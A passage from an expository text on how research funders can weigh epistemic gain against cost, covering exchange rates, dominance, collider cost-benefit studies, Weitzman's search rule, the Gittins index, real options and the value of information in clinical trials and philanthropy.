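| Above 2 | Neither | Neither |

People are most likely to go wrong on the second row. At an exchange rate of 1.4, B has a net value of 30 − 28 = 2, so it is worth carrying out. But A has a net value of 3, so a funder who can choose only one should choose A. B's ratio of 1.5 is above the exchange rate, but it is an average over all of B's cost. The 15 units that B costs beyond A yield only 1.33 units of gain each, which is below the exchange rate.

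When comparing more than two designs, health economists first discard those that are never the best choice. *Cost-effectiveness of early detection of breast cancer in Catalonia (Spain)*, which compares screening strategies, calls a strategy dominated if another is cheaper and more effective. It also discards strategies that a mixture of two others would improve on, which is called extended dominance. Suppose a third design, M, costs 12 and yields 15. It yields more than A and costs less than B, so neither dominates it. But going from A to M adds 0.71 units of gain per unit of cost, while going from M to B adds 1.88. Anyone whose exchange rate is low enough to justify choosing M over A should therefore choose B over M, so M is never the best choice.

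A health service can create the mixture by giving some patients one treatment and the rest the other, but a research funder with one site can't build eight-fifteenths of A and seven-fifteenths of B. If the budget is fixed at 12 and has no other use, M is the best design the funder can afford. Extended dominance is therefore a reason to discard a design only if the budget is open or the funder can mix designs.

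Health economists also have two ways of setting the exchange rate, which *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA* describes. They measure gain in quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by health. Under a fixed budget, they fund treatments in order of cost per extra quality-adjusted year, lowest first, until the money runs out. The exchange rate is then the cost per year of the last treatment funded. Alternatively, an authority sets a maximum price per year and adopts every treatment below it. The two methods lead to the same choices only if the treatments below the maximum price use up exactly the budget. A research funder who sets λ too low will likewise approve more projects than it can pay for.

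### Whether gain and cost can share a unit

The examples have assumed that gain and cost are measured in the same unit, as Fischer's formula requires. But Fischer notes that gains are hard to compare with costs, especially in foundational research. An exchange rate lets a funder measure them in different units, but the funder still has to say how much knowledge a million dollars should buy.

Economists have tried to express the gains in money. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, estimated the collider's costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025. They counted the value of publications to scientists, training to students, new technology to firms, and visits and media coverage to the public. They also included the value that people place on knowledge for its own sake. They gave probability distributions to 19 uncertain quantities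 and ran 10,000 simulations. The benefits exceeded the costs by about €2.9 billion on average, and the chance of a net benefit was about 90%. They set the value of unpredictable applications at zero, because nobody could say what use society would have for the Higgs boson.

Catalano, Florio and Giffoni (2016), in *Willingness to pay for basic research*, surveyed members of the public about discoveries at the collider to find out what they would pay for knowledge itself. The average answer was a single payment of €7.70, which would total about €3.1 billion if 400 million people paid it. This is a kind of exchange rate between money and knowledge, and since the public pays for colliders, its opinion should count in deciding how much to spend on particle physics. But the survey put a price on a whole field. It can't be used to compare two experiments within the field, and most respondents could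 hardly judge how much either would explain. Florio and colleagues concede that the answers may also include some hope of practical applications.

*Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025) suggests that the knowledge from an accelerator is worth at least the cost of the publications, the fees for using the facility and the resources its users invest. This makes sense if the users are spending their own money and know what they are getting. But this spending is a circular measure of epistemic gain, because a collaboration that wasted half its time would appear to have produced more knowledge than an efficient one with the same results. Most users also spend public grants, so their spending is weak evidence of what they would give up for the knowledge.

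The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (Benedikt et al., eds., 2025) estimates that the benefits of CERN's proposed collider would exceed its costs by about 4 billion Swiss francs, with a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.2. The report leaves the effects of increased knowledge out of both figures, on the grounds that nobody can predict them. The figures may be relevant to a finance ministry, but they would be the same for a machine with equal costs and side benefits and no interesting physics.

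*Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015), a reply to an earlier version of the analysis by Florio and colleagues, argues that a purely economic valuation of new basic knowledge seems impossible. It also argues that the costs are uncertain, because CERN runs many connected activities and it is unclear how much of its general administration to charge to the Large Hadron Collider. This uncertainty is about as large as the €2.9 billion net benefit. So even costs that are entirely in money may be too uncertain to show whether a project's benefits exceed them.

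None of these methods measures how much physicists would learn. Evaluators who weigh gain against cost by judgement, as Duerr and Fischer propose, in effect decide how much cost a given gain is worth, even if nobody writes this down.

### Deciding with a range of exchange rates

A funder who can't name an exchange rate may still be able to give a range. If only one of A and B can be chosen, a funder who is sure that λ is between 0.8 and 1.2 should choose B, and one who is sure that it is between 1.4 and 1.9 should choose A. A range from 1 to 1.6 doesn't settle the choice, but the funder then only has to decide whether λ is above or below 1.33.

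The estimates of gain can be ranges too. If B's expected gain is between 26 and 34 units, B yields 16 to 24 units more than A, and the critical exchange rate is between 1.07 and 1.6. A funder whose exchange rate is at most 1 should choose B even on the lowest estimate.

Liesiö and colleagues developed a method that compares whole sets of projects. The funder gives ranges for the value of each project and for the importance of each kind of benefit. A computer then discards an affordable set if another affordable set is at least as good throughout those ranges and better somewhere within them. The funder can immediately approve core projects, which are in all the remaining sets, and reject exterior projects, which are in none. Borderline projects are in only some of the remaining sets, and only these are worth more discussion or better estimates.

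Suppose a funder has money for three projects and receives six proposals of equal cost. Three are in physics and would yield 9, 6 and 3 units of progress in that field. The other three are in biology and would yield 8, 5 and 2 units in that field. Which three projects are best depends on how much a unit of progress in biology is worth in units of progress in physics.

| Value of one biology unit, in physics units | Best three projects |
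|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | All three in physics |
| 0.375 to 1.2 | The best two in physics and the best in biology |
| 1.2 to 4.5 | The best in physics and the best two in biology |
| Above 4.5 | All three in biology |

If everyone on the committee values a biology unit at between 0.5 and 2 physics units, the best project in each field is core and the worst is exterior. The committee only has to discuss the second-best projects, and that decision depends on whether a biology unit is worth more than 1.2 physics units.

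Liesiö reports that researchers have used the method to develop research agendas for the Finnish forestry industry and for an international programme on wood science. In a telecommunications company, staff evaluated possible products by email, and workshop participants used the results to choose the final set. These cases show that people without much mathematics can use the method and will accept it, but not that it led to better choices than the organisations would have made without it.

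### Projects from distant fields

The method helps little if nobody can give a range. If a biology unit could be worth anything from almost nothing to far more than a physics unit, all four rows of the table are possible and all six projects are borderline. The committee still knows not to fund the second-best physics project ahead of the best, but it has no basis for choosing between physics and biology.

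Fischer points out that even the easy rules make the strong assumptions that people can compare epistemic gains at all and that supporters of rival projects largely agree about what those gains are worth. Both assumptions are more doubtful when the projects have little in common. Metcalfe and Georghiou argue that as science specialises into narrower fields, fewer people understand any two of them well enough to compare their worth, and that peer reviewers have the same difficulty even across subfields.

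A well-informed judge may be unable to say which of two projects is better even if they aren't equally good. A small change in price can test whether they are equal. Suppose the judge has no preference between a study of dark matter and a study of cell division, each costing $10 million, and the dark matter study then becomes $50,000 cheaper. If the two had been exactly equal, the judge should now prefer the dark matter study, but most people would probably still have no preference. Either the judge doesn't know the exact exchange rate between the two kinds of knowledge, or no exact rate exists. More information might help if the judge doesn't know the rate, but it can't produce a complete ranking if there is no rate to know.

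Agencies often avoid the question by giving each field a fixed share of the budget, but the shares still imply a range of exchange rates. A committee that reserves two of its three places for physics will fund the two best physics projects and the best biology project. According to the table, that is the best choice only if a biology unit is worth between 0.375 and 1.2 physics units. Calculating this range gives the biologists on the committee a specific claim to dispute, though it doesn't show that the shares are right.

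Metcalfe and Georghiou avoid the difficulty by choosing a different goal. If research aims to increase national wealth, the funder can rank projects from any field by how much they contribute to it. They propose this for only part of the research budget and admit that other motives can justify fundamental science. They compare science without an economic purpose to the performing arts, calling it a worthy activity whose main audience is the scientists themselves. Their measure makes projects comparable by leaving out the benefit that the astronomers wanted, so it assigns no value to a discovery about the early universe that has no economic use.

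### Consistent questions without exact numbers

Metcalfe and Georghiou don't expect an investment framework to give precise answers, even for applied research. They think people should judge it by whether it leads them to ask "logically consistent questions" about spending. Their example is a five-year research programme whose costs have a present value of £1 million at an interest rate of 10%. The first application will come five years after the research ends. Since the benefits are unknown, they calculate how large the benefits would have to be for the programme to break even. It would need about £362,000 a year if the benefits last until twenty years from now, or about £272,000 a year if they last until thirty years from now.

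To judge whether benefits on that scale are likely, the funder can ask what products would come out of the research and when, which existing products they would replace, and how much better they would be. These questions have at least rough answers because existing products have known prices and sales. The choice of interest rate makes more difference to the calculation than the extra ten years, since at a rate of zero the benefits needed over the twenty-year period fall to about £100,000 a year.

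The same approach works for epistemic gain if the people involved can compare one result with another. At an exchange rate of 1.5, B's extra cost of 15 requires an extra gain of 22.5, so B would need to yield 32.5 instead of 30 to match A. Physicists who can't put a number on B's gain can describe what B would find that A would not, and ask whether they would give up two projects like A to know it.

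A funder can also check its decisions against one another. Duerr and Fischer require an evaluator's trade-offs to fit the evaluator's judgements about other cases. Suppose an agency pays an extra 15 for 20 more units of gain in one competition, but refuses to pay an extra 15 for 25 more units in another competition within the same field. The first decision makes sense only if the agency's exchange rate λ is at most 1.33 units of gain per unit of cost, and the second only if λ is at least 1.67. Reversing both decisions would give the agency 5 more units of gain at no extra cost, whatever its exchange rate.

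## The order of work and the option to stop

The ratio and difference rules assume that the funder pays a project's whole cost and gets its whole expected gain. But research usually proceeds in stages, and researchers can drop a project after a bad early result. The rules undervalue such a project because they include the full cost of the later stages, which researchers would skip in that case.

Suppose a project has a 20% chance of a result worth 100 units. It begins with a pilot study that costs 2 units, and the main study costs another 30. Committing to both studies at the start loses 12 units on average, since 0.2 × 100 − 32 = −12.

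Now suppose the pilot gives an encouraging result in 90% of the cases in which the main study would succeed, and in 20% of the cases in which it would fail. The chance of an encouraging pilot is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. After one, the chance of success is 0.18/0.34, or about 53%, so the main study is well worth its cost. After a discouraging pilot the chance is about 3%, and the researchers should stop. The expected net gain from starting is

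0.18 × 100 − 0.34 × 30 − 2 = 5.8 units.

The option to stop is therefore worth 17.8 units, the difference between 5.8 and −12. It saves 19.8 units on average by avoiding the main study in 66% of cases, and it loses 2 units because a discouraging pilot result sometimes ends a project that would have succeeded.

A cheap pilot can still be a waste. If it gave an encouraging result in 60% of cases where the main study would succeed and 40% of cases where it would fail, an encouraging result would raise the chance of success only to 27%, and the main study would still lose money on average. The researchers ought to stop regardless of the pilot's result, so they should not run it. A pilot is also useless to people who will continue whatever it shows, perhaps because of sunk costs.

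When researchers can choose the order of work, they should start with the stage with the lowest cost relative to its chance of ending the project. Suppose a new detector needs a sensor, which costs 10 units to develop and has a 50% chance of failing, and a cooling system, which costs 30 units and has a 10% chance of failing. Starting with the sensor costs 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 units on average. Starting with the cooling system costs 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 39 units.

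### When to continue

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a stopping rule for projects that pay off only at the end. At any point, let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected final benefit and σ the standard deviation of that benefit. The funder should continue if

C < E[Y | Y > μ],

where Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right side is the average value of Y in the cases where it exceeds μ. The table gives the lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing when finishing would cost 10 units.

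| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 20 | −10.4 |

With no uncertainty, the rule is the same as for a single purchase. As uncertainty grows, the funder should accept a lower expected benefit, because the benefit could prove much higher than expected and the funder can avoid the worst outcomes by stopping. In the last row, the funder should continue even when the expected benefit is negative before subtracting costs. A new technology can have a negative benefit if it is worse than the one already in use. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of an oil company that expects to lose money on a field but commissions a cheap seismographic test, and builds a rig only if the test is encouraging.

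The exact thresholds rest on the strong assumptions that the funder reviews the project continuously, that news arrives in small pieces with no sudden breakthroughs, and that the standard deviation falls in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman chose proportionality partly because so little was known about real projects. One economist they cite thought that uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost, and another thought that it often falls more slowly. If it falls faster, early work is especially informative and the funder should be more lenient at the start.

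### Weitzman's rule

A laboratory with several ways of reaching the same goal also has to decide which to try first. Weitzman (1979) modelled this in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* as a choice among closed boxes. Each box is a project with a known cost c and an uncertain prize x. The researcher knows the probabilities of the possible prizes but must pay c to open the box and learn x. They can open boxes in any order and stop at any time, but keep only the best prize found.

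In Weitzman's example, a research department is looking for a cheaper way to make some commodity. It is considering two technologies, alpha and omega, and would use only one of them even if both worked.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Prize | 100 or 55, with even odds | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Expected prize minus cost | 62.5 | 28 |
| Reservation value | 70 | 140 |

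The department should start with omega, although most people would probably start with alpha because it is cheaper, has a higher expected prize and cannot fail completely.

The last row of the table explains why. A project's reservation value z is the size of prize already in hand at which paying to investigate the project stops being worthwhile. It is the solution of

c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The right side is the average improvement on a prize of z, counting cases with no improvement as zero. For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z = 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z = 140.

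Weitzman proved that the best plan is to investigate projects in order of reservation value, highest first, and to stop when the best prize in hand exceeds the reservation value of every remaining project. The department should therefore try omega, stop if it yields 240, and otherwise try alpha. This plan is worth

−20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × (77.5 − 15) = 78 units.

If the department starts with alpha, it should always go on to omega, because even a prize of 100 is below omega's reservation value. That plan is worth 75 units. Starting with omega is worth 3 more because it has a one-in-five chance of saving alpha's cost of 15.

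These figures follow *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023), which leaves out the interest and delays in Weitzman's original example. In the original, the interest rate is 10% per period, alpha takes one period and omega takes two. Omega should still go first, but starting with it is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. At 11% interest, alpha should go first. The best order is therefore sensitive to small changes in the estimates, though choosing the wrong order loses little value when the two plans are so close.

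A project's place in the order doesn't measure its overall value. If the department could investigate only one technology, it should choose alpha, since 62.5 is more than 28. A funder who can afford only some of the projects can't use Weitzman's rule to pick the best few, but the rule gives the right order once the funder has picked them.

Only payoffs above z affect the reservation value. If omega's failures yielded 50 instead of nothing, its reservation value would still be 140. Spreading out the top of the payoff distribution raises the reservation value, so long shots often belong early in the order. For a project that costs c and yields R with probability p and nothing otherwise, z = R − c/p. If all projects have the same R, the researcher should start with the one with the highest ratio of success probability to cost, p/c. The same ratio favours the one-day check in the earlier example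 of a faulty instrument.

*Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) gives a short proof that the rule is optimal. In the proof, an investor pays for every investigation and in return takes any part of the final prize x that exceeds that project's reservation value z. By the definition of z, the average excess equals the cost of investigating. The investor therefore breaks even on average if the researcher accepts every prize that exceeds its project's reservation value, and loses money otherwise. The researcher pays nothing but can get no more than the smaller of x and z from any project. So no plan can be worth more, on average, than the largest of these capped prizes.

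Weitzman's rule reaches that limit. The researcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value z, so a prize above its own box's z also exceeds the z of every remaining box, and the researcher stops and keeps it. In the example, omega's capped prize is 140 or 0, and alpha's is 70 or 55. The expected value of the larger capped prize is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78 units, the same as the best plan's expected yield.

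### Findings that add up and findings that inform

The model fits rival ways of doing one job, such as several designs for the same sensor, because a laboratory that has the best design gains little from the second best. When every finding adds value, the model no longer fits. For example, if the department could use both alpha and omega and add their savings together, it should investigate both, and the order would matter only because of delay.

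Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, studied cases in between, such as a student who tries several subjects before choosing a major and benefits from every course. They considered a broad class of ways to value a set of findings. They found that, within this class, a generalised version of Weitzman's rule is best for all costs and probabilities only if each finding contributes an amount that does not depend on the others, and the best finding adds a bonus.

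It can still work in particular cases. Suppose a laboratory is screening compounds, all successes are alike, and each further success is worth less than the one before. Olszewski and Weber show that the laboratory should test compounds in order of c/p, lowest first, and stop when c/p exceeds the value of one more success. If the first success is worth 100 units and the second 30, a compound that costs 4 to test and has a 10% chance of working (c/p = 40) is worth testing before the first success but not after it.

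Weitzman's model also assumes that the result of one project reveals nothing about the others. This is often false in science. For instance, if exactly one of several hypotheses can be true, refuting one makes the others more probable.

Suppose two drugs each have a 50% chance of working. Drug A costs 10 to test and would be worth 100 if it worked, so its reservation value is 80. Drug B costs 2 to test and would be worth 60, so its reservation value is 56. If the results are independent, the laboratory should test A first, which gives an expected 54 units against 53 for testing B first. But if both drugs block the same protein, and either both work or neither does, testing A first is worth 40 units and testing B first is worth 43. The test of B then serves as a pilot for A, because if B fails, the laboratory can avoid the cost of testing A.

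Weitzman thought it plausible that researchers should prioritize projects that are informative about other projects, but doubted that a simple rule could capture this except in elementary cases. Later results support that doubt. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when prizes can be related in any way, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would yield.

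Investigating projects one at a time also takes longer. If the department starts alpha and omega together, it always pays for both and expects 75 units, 3 fewer than if it starts with omega and waits for the result. It should run them in parallel if it expects the delay to lose it more than 3 units. Separate laboratories often pursue rival projects at the same time, and how a research community should divide its effort among projects is a further question.

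### Looking first, looking partly, or not looking

Weitzman's researcher has to investigate a project before using its result. Doval (2014) drops this requirement in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*. In her example, a student can visit two schools at a cost of 0.25 each. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 0 or 3, with equal probability. The schools' reservation values are 4 and 2.5, so if the student can attend only a school they have visited, they should visit A first.

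If the student can enrol without a visit, visiting B first is better. If B is worth 0, the student enrols in A unseen and saves the cost of the second visit. If B is worth 3, the student visits A to see whether it is worth 5. This plan yields 2.63 on average, compared with 2.56 for visiting A first.

Doval gives each option a second threshold, the backup value b, which solves c = E[max(b − x, 0)]. When only one uninspected option is left, a person whose best alternative is worth less than b should take that option unseen. School A has both the higher reservation value and the higher backup value, so it is the best school to inspect and also the best to take unseen. Inspecting it first rules out taking it unseen and saving the inspection cost. Doval proves that Weitzman's order is still right when the options with higher reservation values have lower backup values. This happens when the options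 have the same inspection cost and the same average worth but differ in how widely their worth is spread.

*Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) shows that outside such cases the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that always finds the best plan quickly when there are many options. Even the order in which to inspect two options can depend on what inspecting a third reveals. Doval's version suits a laboratory choosing software or a commercial assay, which it can use without testing, while Weitzman's suits one that wants to publish a result, since it has to do the study first.

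Researchers can also carry out part of a project before deciding whether to complete it. If this first stage is compulsory, reservation values still give the best order, but they change as results arrive. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) shows how to calculate them by working backwards from the last stage. The project at the start of this section has a reservation value of 32.2 before its pilot. An encouraging pilot raises this to 43.3, and a discouraging one lowers it far below zero. So a laboratory that already has a result worth 35 should not start the pilot, but if it gets that result from another project after an encouraging pilot, it should still go on to the main study.

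The problem is again hard if researchers may skip the partial look and go straight to the full study. Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025) proved this in *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, but they also found simple threshold policies that are provably close to the best. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, earlier work by Aouad and others showed that a researcher who decides in advance which projects to look at partly can always get at least 63% of the greatest possible expected value. A funder can therefore decide which proposals need pilots before any results come in and lose at most 37% of that value, and the loss should usually be smaller.

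All these rules require probabilities for the prizes. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2025) consider someone who has none and instead tries to minimise their greatest possible regret, meaning how far they fall short of what they would have achieved had they known every prize. Auster and Che find that such a person becomes less likely to search as the number of options grows. If the prizes may be related in any way, the person does not search at all once there are enough options.

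The worst case is a single prize hidden among many identical boxes. If a prize worth 100 is equally likely to be in any of 19 boxes that cost 10 each to open, finding it takes an average of 10 attempts, which cost as much as the prize is worth. Auster and Che conclude that the fear of searching the wrong options causes this behaviour, and that recommendations or differences in cost can reduce it by giving people a place to start. This may describe how people feel about a wide-open question, but it is a poor guide for a funder with even rough probabilities. Extra options can never make things worse for someone who maximises expected value, because they can be ignored.

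### The Gittins index

Many lines of research yield results along the way, so researchers have to choose which one to work on next. The statistician John Gittins found a general solution in the 1970s, in the form of an index. The index seems to have come out of research planning, judging by the titles of early papers in Cambridge Core's *Crossref Citations*, which include "An index for sequential project selection" (1971) and "Resource allocation in speculative chemical research" (1974).

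A project's Gittins index is the certain yield at which a researcher would be indifferent between taking that yield forever and working on the project for a while, with the freedom to switch later. The best policy is always to work on the project with the highest index. Weitzman's reservation value is the special case in which a project yields its whole prize at the end.

Suppose a new technique has a 30% chance of yielding 10 units a year and otherwise yields nothing, and one year's work would show which. Results a year later count for 90% as much. A researcher who tries the technique, and switches to a certain yield of k if it fails, expects

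3 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 9k = 30 + 6.3k,

where 90 is the present value of 10 units a year from the second year on. Taking the certain yield from the start is worth 10k. The two are equal when k is about 8.1, which is the technique's index. The researcher should therefore try it in preference to an established method that yields 8 units a year, even though its own expected yield in the first year is only 3. If results a year later counted for only half as much, the index would fall to 4.6, because there would be less time in which to benefit from a success.

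The index suits a laboratory dividing a technician's time among several independent lines of work. It is optimal only if projects stay as they are while nobody works on them and switching between them is free. Real projects change when a rival publishes first or a trained student leaves. Scully and Terenin argue that policies based on the index often perform well even when they are not optimal.

The standard index is also suitable only when the goal is the total yield along the way. According to *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015), rules of this kind give more patients the better treatment but severely reduce a trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. Once the rule favours one treatment, few patients get the other, so the trial provides little more information about it. The standard index is therefore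 unsuitable for researchers who mainly want to know which treatment is better, though the paper proposes a modified rule to address this.

*Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022) studied structural biology laboratories in a $1.3 billion US National Institutes of Health programme between 2000 and 2015. Each project aimed to determine the structure of one protein. The laboratories made 961,260 experimental trials on 335,553 projects, and 98% of the trials failed. They tried 71% of the projects only once.

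Zhuo fitted several decision rules to the choices of the four largest laboratories. The best fit was a rule that ranks each project by the upper end of the plausible range for its yield, which favours projects that researchers know little about. A later version, *Exploitation vs. Exploration in Research Labs* (Zhuo, 2025), reports that a rule of this type fits better than the Gittins index or always choosing the project that currently looks best. The laboratories may still have chosen well, because they used the results of past trials to predict the success of other projects. The projects were therefore not independent, and the Gittins index need not have been optimal.

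In Zhuo's simulations, laboratories that never explored produced 51% fewer structures. That figure depends on the fitted model, because nobody observed a laboratory that didn't explore. The projects were also unusually easy to count and compare, so the result may not carry over to fields where one project takes years.

### The value of waiting

A funder can also postpone a decision. Economists call the right to make an investment later a real option, by analogy with financial options, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this approach for uncertain, irreversible investments. Kleinberg and colleagues use it to interpret Weitzman's reservation value as the fixed price in such an option.

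Suppose an observatory would cost 80 units, which nobody could recover. It would yield 150 units if a certain kind of faint object is common and 30 if it is rare, and the two cases are equally likely. The expected net gain from building now is 90 − 80 = 10 units. But a survey already under way will show within a year how common the objects are. If the funder waits, it will build only if they are common. The expected net gain from waiting is therefore 0.5 × (150 − 80) = 35 units next year. If later results count for 90% as much, that is worth 31.5 units today, or 21.5 more than building now.

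So a positive net gain shows that building now is better than never building, but not that it is better than building later. Waiting also has drawbacks, such as the loss of trained people that Fischer fears if no machine follows the Large Hadron Collider. If the drawbacks of a year's delay come to more than 21.5 units, the funder should build at once.

Waiting is also pointless if nobody else will produce the information. Without the survey, the funder would know no more next year and would only get the same 10 units later. It would do better to pay for a small survey of its own. Uncertainty is a reason to start when the first stage is cheap and informative, but to wait when the commitment is large and the information will come from elsewhere. With a collider, for example, a funder may have good reason to pay for a feasibility study now and put off digging the tunnel until existing experiments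 have produced results.

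## Calculating a study's value from the decisions it would improve

In the observatory example, the survey was valuable because it would improve the decision about whether to build. Health economists calculate the value of real studies the same way, since most clinical trials inform a specific decision, such as whether hospitals should adopt a new treatment. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the method for businesses seeking to maximise profit, and health economists later adapted it to maximise health.

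Health economists can measure both gain and cost in money because they put a price on a quality-adjusted life-year. A treatment's net benefit is the value of the health it produces minus the cost of providing it.

### Perfect information, a real trial and the trial's cost

Suppose a new treatment has a 60% chance of producing a net benefit £1,000 per patient higher than the old one, and a 40% chance of producing one £800 lower. A health service that adopts it now expects to gain 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 800 = £280 per patient. The table shows how much each case contributes to the expected gain, and what would happen if the health service could learn more before choosing.

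| Plan | If the new treatment is better | If it is worse | Total per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt it now | £600 | −£320 | £280 |
| Run a trial that is right 80% of the time, then choose | £480 | −£64 | £416 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | £600 | £0 | £600 |

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected benefit of choosing once all the uncertainty is gone, minus the expected benefit of choosing now. Here it is 600 − 280 = £320 per patient. In general, if NB(d, θ) is the net benefit of treatment d when the unknown facts are θ, then

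EVPI = E[max_d NB(d, θ)] − max_d E[NB(d, θ)].

No study of the question can be worth more than this. With 10,000 patients the limit is £3.2 million, so a funder can reject a more expensive study without estimating its accuracy.

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the same difference for a study that leaves some uncertainty. If X is the study's result,

EVSI = E_X[max_d E[NB(d, θ) | X]] − max_d E[NB(d, θ)].

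A favourable trial result would raise the chance that the new treatment is better from 60% to 86%, so the health service should adopt it. An unfavourable result would lower the chance to 27%, so the service should keep the old treatment. On average, the trial would save £256 per patient by detecting most of the cases in which the new treatment is worse, and lose £120 by sometimes rejecting a better treatment. The EVSI is the difference, £136. It can never be negative, by Good's theorem.

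The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) subtracts the cost of the study. If the decision affects N patients and the study costs C,

ENBS = N × EVSI − C.

For 10,000 patients, the trial's expected benefit is £1.36 million. The trial costs £1 million, so its expected net benefit is £360,000 and it is worth running.

The 10,000 patients have to be those whose treatment the result can still affect. If the disease affects 1,000 people a year for ten years and the trial takes three years, only 7,000 patients remain when it ends. The benefit is then £952,000, and the trial is no longer worth its cost.

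Researchers can use the same quantities to design a study. A trial that was right 90% of the time would have an EVSI of £228 per patient, £92 more than one that was right 80% of the time, so for 10,000 patients the improvement is worth up to £920,000. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (2025) uses this approach to compare 24 possible trials of an online programme for keeping weight off. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (2026) proposes recalculating the net benefit as data arrive and continuing the trial only while it is high enough.

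How much a trial is worth also depends on how close the decision is beforehand.

| Chance that the new treatment is better | Best choice without a trial | EVPI per patient | EVSI per patient | Net benefit of the £1 million trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Old | £300 | £128 | £0.28 million |
| 45% | New, narrowly | £440 | £262 | £1.62 million |
| 60% | New | £320 | £136 | £0.36 million |
| 90% | New | £80 | £0 | −£1 million |

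In the last row, there is still a one-in-ten chance of harming every patient, but a trial that is 80% reliable could not change the decision. The health service should either run a more accurate trial or not run one.

### Two trials and their estimated value

Funders seldom use these calculations. Tuffaha (2019) observes that expert panels usually judge proposals on merits such as rigour and feasibility, with little or no explicit estimate of value for money. One obstacle is that building and checking a full disease model can take longer than a funding round allows. In *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence*, Glynn, Gc and colleagues (2024) propose a faster method that needs only nine pieces of information, most of which a grant application already contains.

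They applied it to RaCeR 2, a proposed British trial of 638 patients recovering from surgery on torn shoulder tendons. Patients normally keep the arm in a sling for four weeks. The trial would compare this with letting them take the sling off and start moving when they feel able. Its main outcome would be a pain and disability score from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

A pilot study had found that patients who chose for themselves scored 5.5 points lower for pain and disability on average, but the 95% interval ran from 19.8 points lower to 8.7 points higher. That left a 22% chance that the new approach was worse. If the health service adopted it on this evidence, the 9,000 people who have the operation each year would suffer an expected total of 8,584 more points than if the service always used the better approach.

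Glynn and colleagues assumed the answer would stay useful for 20 years and, giving later years less weight, estimated the total loss from uncertainty at 123,467 points. Because the trial would take four and a half years to report, it could prevent 87,727 points of that loss. The trial would cost £1.8 million, or about £21 per point, which is roughly £4,500 per quality-adjusted life-year.

This is an EVPI calculation, so it overstates the trial's value by assuming that 638 patients would be enough to remove all uncertainty. The result also depends heavily on the 20-year assumption. If better rehabilitation methods replaced both approaches after ten years, the trial would prevent less than half as much harm.

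Glynn and colleagues also varied how much improvement the new approach would need to show to make up for any extra expense or side effects. With no required improvement, the trial could prevent the loss of 87,727 points. This rose to 249,555 with a requirement of 6 points, then fell to 112,250 with a requirement of 10. The peak is close to the pilot's estimate of 5.5 points, where the two approaches are almost equally good choices.

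The applicants included the analysis in their bid to the National Institute for Health and Care Research, Britain's main public funder of such trials, and the institute paid for the trial. Applicants can therefore do the calculation in time for a bid, but the funder might have approved this trial without it. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *RaCeR 2* (2023), recruitment ended in November 2025 and the study should finish in April 2027.

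Calculating the value of sample information can give more guidance on how to design a trial. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* (2025) considers whether to extend a trial of assessing patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. The original trial had recruited too few people to have its target 90% chance of detecting a difference in how often treatment failed.

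| Further participants | Cost | Data collected | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,267, to reach the original target | £2.37 million | Clinical outcomes only | £17.2 million |
| 1,267, to reach the original target | £2.37 million | Also costs and quality of life | £241.5 million |
| 840, the best size | £1.85 million | Also costs and quality of life | £241.7 million |

The study's value varies fourteenfold depending on what the researchers measure, but hardly changes if they recruit another 427 people. The usual method of setting a trial's size would not show this, because it is based on the chance of detecting a difference and leaves out the value of the answer.

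### A funder that uses the calculation

GiveWell, an American organisation that directs donations to programmes in poor countries, pays for trials partly to decide where its later grants should go. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) reports that GiveWell spends around $10 million a year on new randomised trials and uses the value of information as one input to those spending decisions. In 2025 it made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, specifically to gain information for later funding decisions, according to GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026).

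Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, gives a worked example. GiveWell measures programmes against simply handing out cash. A trial costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of a good result. If the result is good, GiveWell will move $10 million a year for ten years from programmes that do 10 times as much good per dollar as cash to one that does 11 times as much. Before any discount for delay, the expected gain is

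0.3 × $100 million × (11 − 10) = $30 million

worth of cash transfers, or 15 times the cost of the trial. After discounting, it is about 12 times the cost. The $2 million would do 10 times as much good as cash if GiveWell spent it on existing programmes, so the trial is the better use of the money, but only just. If the chance of a good result were 24% instead of 30%, the existing programmes would be better. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within six percentage points with much confidence.

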